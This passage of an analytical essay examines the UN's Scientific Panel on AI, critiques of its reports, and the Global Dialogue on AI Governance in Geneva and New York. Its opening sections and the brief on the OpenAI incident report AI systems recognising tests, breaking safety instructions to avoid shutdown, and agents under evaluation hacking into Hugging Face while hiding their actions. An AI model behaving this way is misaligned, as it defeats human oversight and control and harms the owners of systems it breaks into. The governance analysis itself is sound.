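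The members were most worried about oversight. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members concluded that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

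The panel left out military AI, as the resolution requires. It said it could not draw confident conclusions on several subjects, including AI's effect on jobs, its environmental harm and how far it helps non-state groups make biological weapons. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about which ones work.

### Evidence that may come too late

The members base their main argument for acting under uncertainty on what they call the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to regulate well, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A government that acts early may regulate the wrong thing, and one that waits may find the damage hard to undo. Bengio gave the example of employment studies, which take a year or two and so describe the effects of older systems.

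This argument doesn't by itself favour strict rules, since a bad law can also be hard to undo. It most strongly supports measures that would produce evidence sooner, such as incident reporting and access for independent testers, which are useful whether progress continues or stalls. Bengio made the related point that decisions should hold up across several plausible futures, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do even six months ahead.

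### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. It is close to the ad hoc reports on new risks that the Advisory Body had asked for.

The members defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to it: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

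The members gave two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity while safeguards fell behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better security would deal with much of the first problem but might not deal with the second, because an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

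People stopped the agents, so the incident shows the elements of a loss of control more clearly than it shows an actual loss of control. The members concluded that this success does not assure that people could control more capable systems. They separated what happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control or treat uncertainty as a sign of safety. The press release is less restrained in places, as in its claim that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

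The members looked for remedies in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI engineering, warned that these practices may not be enough for more autonomous agents. The members also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure at one company can spread across borders.

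The panel's members have considered further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Their next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

### Who is responsible for AI

The most detailed criticism of the preliminary report concerns its definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) compared it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, but the European Union's AI Act still describes AI systems as "designed". The panel left out both ideas and wrote of systems that "perceive, learn and act".

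Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, fears that countries without their own AI researchers will adopt this definition and look for the causes of harm in the machine rather than in a company's decisions. He objects, for example, to the statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. In his account, companies strengthened the habit by training models on human feedback, and executives then released those models. He also says the report contains almost nothing about the people who label data and moderate content.

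The members do assign responsibility in some passages. They wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio approves of a line that blames harm on design and deployment decisions. He therefore goes too far in calling the responsible people "effectively absent". His point about the definition is still valid, and governments are more likely to copy a definition than a remark deep in the text.

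Salvaggio is less convincing on deception. He argues that models do not lie, because developers gave them prompts that did not rule out lying as a way to reach a goal. But a company can be responsible for behaviour it neither wanted nor foresaw, and a regulator needs to know about both the behaviour and the company. The September brief connects the two better, because it traces the danger to training methods and neglected security, both of which people choose.

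### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February, five months before the panel's report. This raises the question of whether governments need both reports.

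The UN defends the panel by saying that it fills a gap no existing body addresses and provides continuing assessments where others produce one-off reports. The second argument is weak against the International AI Safety Report, which is published as a series. The difference in scope is a better defence. The International AI Safety Report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the panel also assesses benefits, jobs, languages and agriculture. Only 29 countries, along with the UN, the OECD and the European Union, nominated advisers to the safety report. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that no single assessment could be fast, inclusive and rigorous enough for everyone, so several should complement one another.

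On risk, however, the two overlap heavily. The panel's members cite the safety report for the evidence dilemma and for the lack of independent safety testing. Because the same person leads both groups, agreement between them should not count as independent confirmation.

### Independence and resources

Panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Three drafters from the United Nations University helped them but answered to the panel on content. The listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The absence of AI companies limits one obvious conflict of interest, but the panel depends on very few donors, and the secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them.

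The members' independence from the UN is less clear. Nine UN staff served as rapporteurs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and wrote that Guterres's proposed global fund may help and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. These statements are hard to reconcile with the co-chairs' insistence that they make no recommendations. Along with the rapporteurs' UN jobs, they give governments that distrust the UN a reason to discount the science, though none of this proves that anyone applied pressure.

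The short timetable also led to mistakes. The executive summary credits automated laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, but the findings support only a tenfold increase in the data these laboratories process. The members also wrote that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing the UN's trade and development body. The number matches the Advisory Body's count, which left out the UN's initiatives.

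More staff and time would help with such errors, but they wouldn't give the panel access to what companies know. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out that a strict preference for peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold privately. The panel's members can ask for this information, but the resolution gives them no way to compel companies to provide it.

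## The Global Dialogue, from proposal to first meeting

The Scientific Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance. The Advisory Body's second recommendation was that governments and other participants meet twice a year to discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The General Assembly instead settled on one meeting a year of up to two days. It gave the meeting no power to take decisions and did not list incidents among its topics.

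### How the Dialogue works

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics, guided by seven listed in the 2025 resolution. The General Assembly decided that the meetings would alternate between Geneva and New York, alongside other UN conferences. Each meeting includes a segment for ministers and other senior officials, a presentation of the panel's report, and thematic discussions. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part.

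Afterwards the co-chairs write a summary. Governments do not negotiate it, so none of them can block it or weaken its wording. It also means that no government has agreed to anything in it.

A government could still describe an AI incident under the topic of safety, or as one of the "lessons learned" that the Assembly wants participants to share. But nobody has to prepare for such an exchange, and the resolution sets no common format that would make reports comparable. The Dialogue also meets only once a year. When the Scientific Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident in September 2026, the next meeting was more than seven months away. The Advisory Body's proposal of two meetings a year would have shortened the wait, but that is still too few for an emergency.

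### From New York to Geneva

The Dialogue began with an informal launch in New York on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The United States had declared its opposition to the project in the Security Council the day before, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador, Egriselda López, and Estonia, Rein Tammsaar. CADE counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. Tammsaar said in the closing session that 4,200 people had registered, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

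The presidents of Estonia, Georgia and Iceland spoke, as did the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini. China sent its minister of industry and information technology. The United States took part only at working level, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings.

The meeting's format left speakers little chance to respond to one another. Countries had three minutes each, while leaders and speakers for groups had five. The microphone then switched off automatically, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. It cut off the American representative during her closing invitation and the speaker for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, near the end of a list of priorities. Time still ran out before all the governments on the list had spoken, and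 the co-chairs apologised to those that had missed their turn. In the thematic discussions, governments and others also had to sign up in advance to comment.

The co-chairs condensed the resolution's seven topics into four thematic discussions. They later identified four areas of "emerging convergence", described in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These areas roughly match the themes of the four discussions.

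| Thematic discussion | Topics from the 2025 resolution | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Unequal computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation |
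| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; compatibility of governance approaches | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and approaches should be compatible |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system |

The match is poorest for safety. Guterres opened the meeting by asking for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate their risks. Tammsaar said at the close that the safety discussion had returned to a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. Yet UN ODET's descriptions of the four areas do not mention testing or controlling advanced AI. The co-chairs evidently found it easier to record agreement on general cooperation than on any particular safeguard.

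These areas are also the co-chairs' own observations. Many speakers called for a global governance system, but they did so individually, as the Dialogue adopted no text, although Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Dialogue "called for" one.

Some practical work accompanied the speeches. López told journalists that governments and other participants had wanted "something concrete", and pointed to a voluntary partnership hub where they can list existing projects and look for partners. The transcript of that press event, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, contains no promise of a joint declaration. UN agencies also presented an expanded database of more than 1,000 of their AI initiatives. UNESCO reviewed the data and counted 623 initiatives for building AI capacity, of which only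 87 involved more than one UN entity. The lack of coordination inside the UN that the Advisory Body criticized in 2024 therefore persists.

Military AI was outside the Dialogue's remit, but speakers raised it anyway. Guterres called for international law to ban weapons that select and kill people without human control. Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, wanted binding rules on military AI wherever voluntary principles fall short. The thematic discussions had no place for either proposal.

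### What governments wanted

The United States objects to the UN having authority over AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, which he associated with bureaucracy and centralised control (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

Katie Strickland, who spoke for the United States in Geneva, was milder. She argued that companies know the state and direction of AI and governments do not, so voluntary cooperation between them is the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. She also wanted partner countries to adopt American companies' "full AI stack", from chips to applications. But governments' lack of information could instead be a reason to require disclosure, since a company can withhold bad news under a voluntary arrangement.

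China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Its minister said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, praised open-source models and supported common standards based on broad consensus. He promised to work through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for the group, urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that breach international law. The group named no country, but the request fits China's complaints about American export controls on chips. China's position also suits its companies, because countries that adopt free Chinese models may later buy other Chinese technology.

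The European Union put evidence and human rights first. In the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission said that political debate was outpacing research and that the Scientific Panel had to work free of external pressure. He offered to share the EU's experience with risk-based rules. He said the meeting would succeed if it clarified the opportunities and challenges and if participants showed that they were willing to keep working together.

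The Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary financing, and a Dialogue that connects discussion with implementation. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, also calls for financing and measurable progress. Indonesia's minister described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said his country has to meet the same high standards as others but lacks the computing power, energy and expertise to do so, and must therefore either take unacceptable risks or fall behind.

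Developing countries disagreed about binding rules. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and wanted auditable rules. Algeria sought a global agreement, and Bahrain was exploring a study for a possible AI treaty. Cambodia's minister preferred an approach based on principles, with companies as partners, and warned against constraining AI's potential.

Viola said that recent developments in advanced AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing across borders. Cambodia asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents, and the Group of Friends wanted countries to share safety-testing data. None of these requests commits anyone to disclose an embarrassing failure, but they suggest that the Advisory Body's idea of sharing information about incidents has more support than its absence from the resolution implies.

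### Is a forum without decisions worth having?

Critics can argue that a meeting without decisions changes little and gives rival powers another platform. The two days in Geneva gave them evidence. The American representative promoted American technology. China's minister recommended Chinese open models and used his speech to invite delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Russia's deputy minister advertised two Russian language models while complaining that leading suppliers restrict access. Brookings sees a widening divide between the United States and China across the summer's AI meetings.

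This is evidence that rivalry shaped the Dialogue. It isn't evidence that the Dialogue made the rivalry worse, since the two powers would have competed for customers and allies anyway. The more serious worry is that their disagreement will keep the forum from dealing with the most advanced systems, which are mostly built by companies in these two countries.

Supporters can point first to the range of countries that took part. The Advisory Body had found 118 countries absent from major AI initiatives outside the UN, but in Geneva ministers from countries such as Malawi and the Maldives addressed the same meeting as the United States and China. The Maldives' minister said his country had not come "to be a footnote". A three-minute speech gave these governments only a little influence, but more than they had over a G7 statement.

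The Dialogue can also help smaller coalitions find members. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly at the time, told journalists that nobody had to wait for all 193 member states to agree, since groups of countries had often moved first on climate and human rights. In her speech, France's minister presented a G7 initiative on protecting children, which Estonia, Brazil and Morocco already supported. A meeting of 163 delegations makes members easier to find, though such coalitions could also form elsewhere.

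The claim that the forum prepares later agreement is harder to assess. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns looked for common ground in governments' statements. They found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Japan or Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. They concluded that a global approach based on human rights divides countries, and they did not expect basic governance principles to produce a common understanding either. They thought real commitments were most likely on universal access to AI, together with countries' ability to set conditions on that access.

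Their conclusion about access is convincing, because it matches what most developing countries asked for and threatens neither the United States nor China. Their evidence on human rights is weaker. A bloc may leave a subject out of a short statement without opposing it, for instance because its members cannot agree on it. Uruguay itself delivered the Group of 77's statement, and Indonesia and India, both members of the group, endorsed human rights in their own speeches. The co-chairs counted human rights as an area of convergence, though governments probably agree more on the phrase than on what it requires of them.

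Brookings points to another division, in the more than 1,500 written submissions that governments and others sent before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came only from those who chose to write, so they are weak evidence of public opinion. But the governments' ranking matters for the next stage, because only governments will agree on its outcome. If they follow it, an agreement on access and training is much more likely than one on testing advanced systems.

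Civil society groups welcomed the first meeting, with reservations. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the co-chairs' efforts to include different participants and calls the Dialogue a welcome beginning, but asks for a more inclusive second meeting with more attention to rights.

The evidence so far supports a limited case for the Dialogue. It has given many governments a place to state what they want and helped show where their demands overlap, but it has not yet led any government or company to accept an obligation.

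### The second Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. According to the United Nations, Baerbock's successor as president of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over coordination from ITU and UNESCO, which ran the secretariat for the Geneva meeting.

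Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who could write down what they had heard. Williams and Cha must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

The resolution does not define a common understanding, set a voting rule or provide for a failure to reach agreement. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as is usual for such texts, a single government could hold out for weaker wording. They had 199 days between their appointment and the opening of the meeting, about seven weeks less than López and Tammsaar said they had spent on their text. But the consultations could continue after May, because the resolution ties their result to the review, not to the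 two-day meeting in New York.

Others have asked for more than a short agreed text. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a roadmap for turning the Dialogue's priorities into a sequence of practical steps. At the close in Geneva, Tammsaar relayed a challenge to arrive in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles. The global fund for AI may be an early test. Baerbock told journalists in July that the UN would set it up before the second Dialogue, but she could not say how much money it would have.
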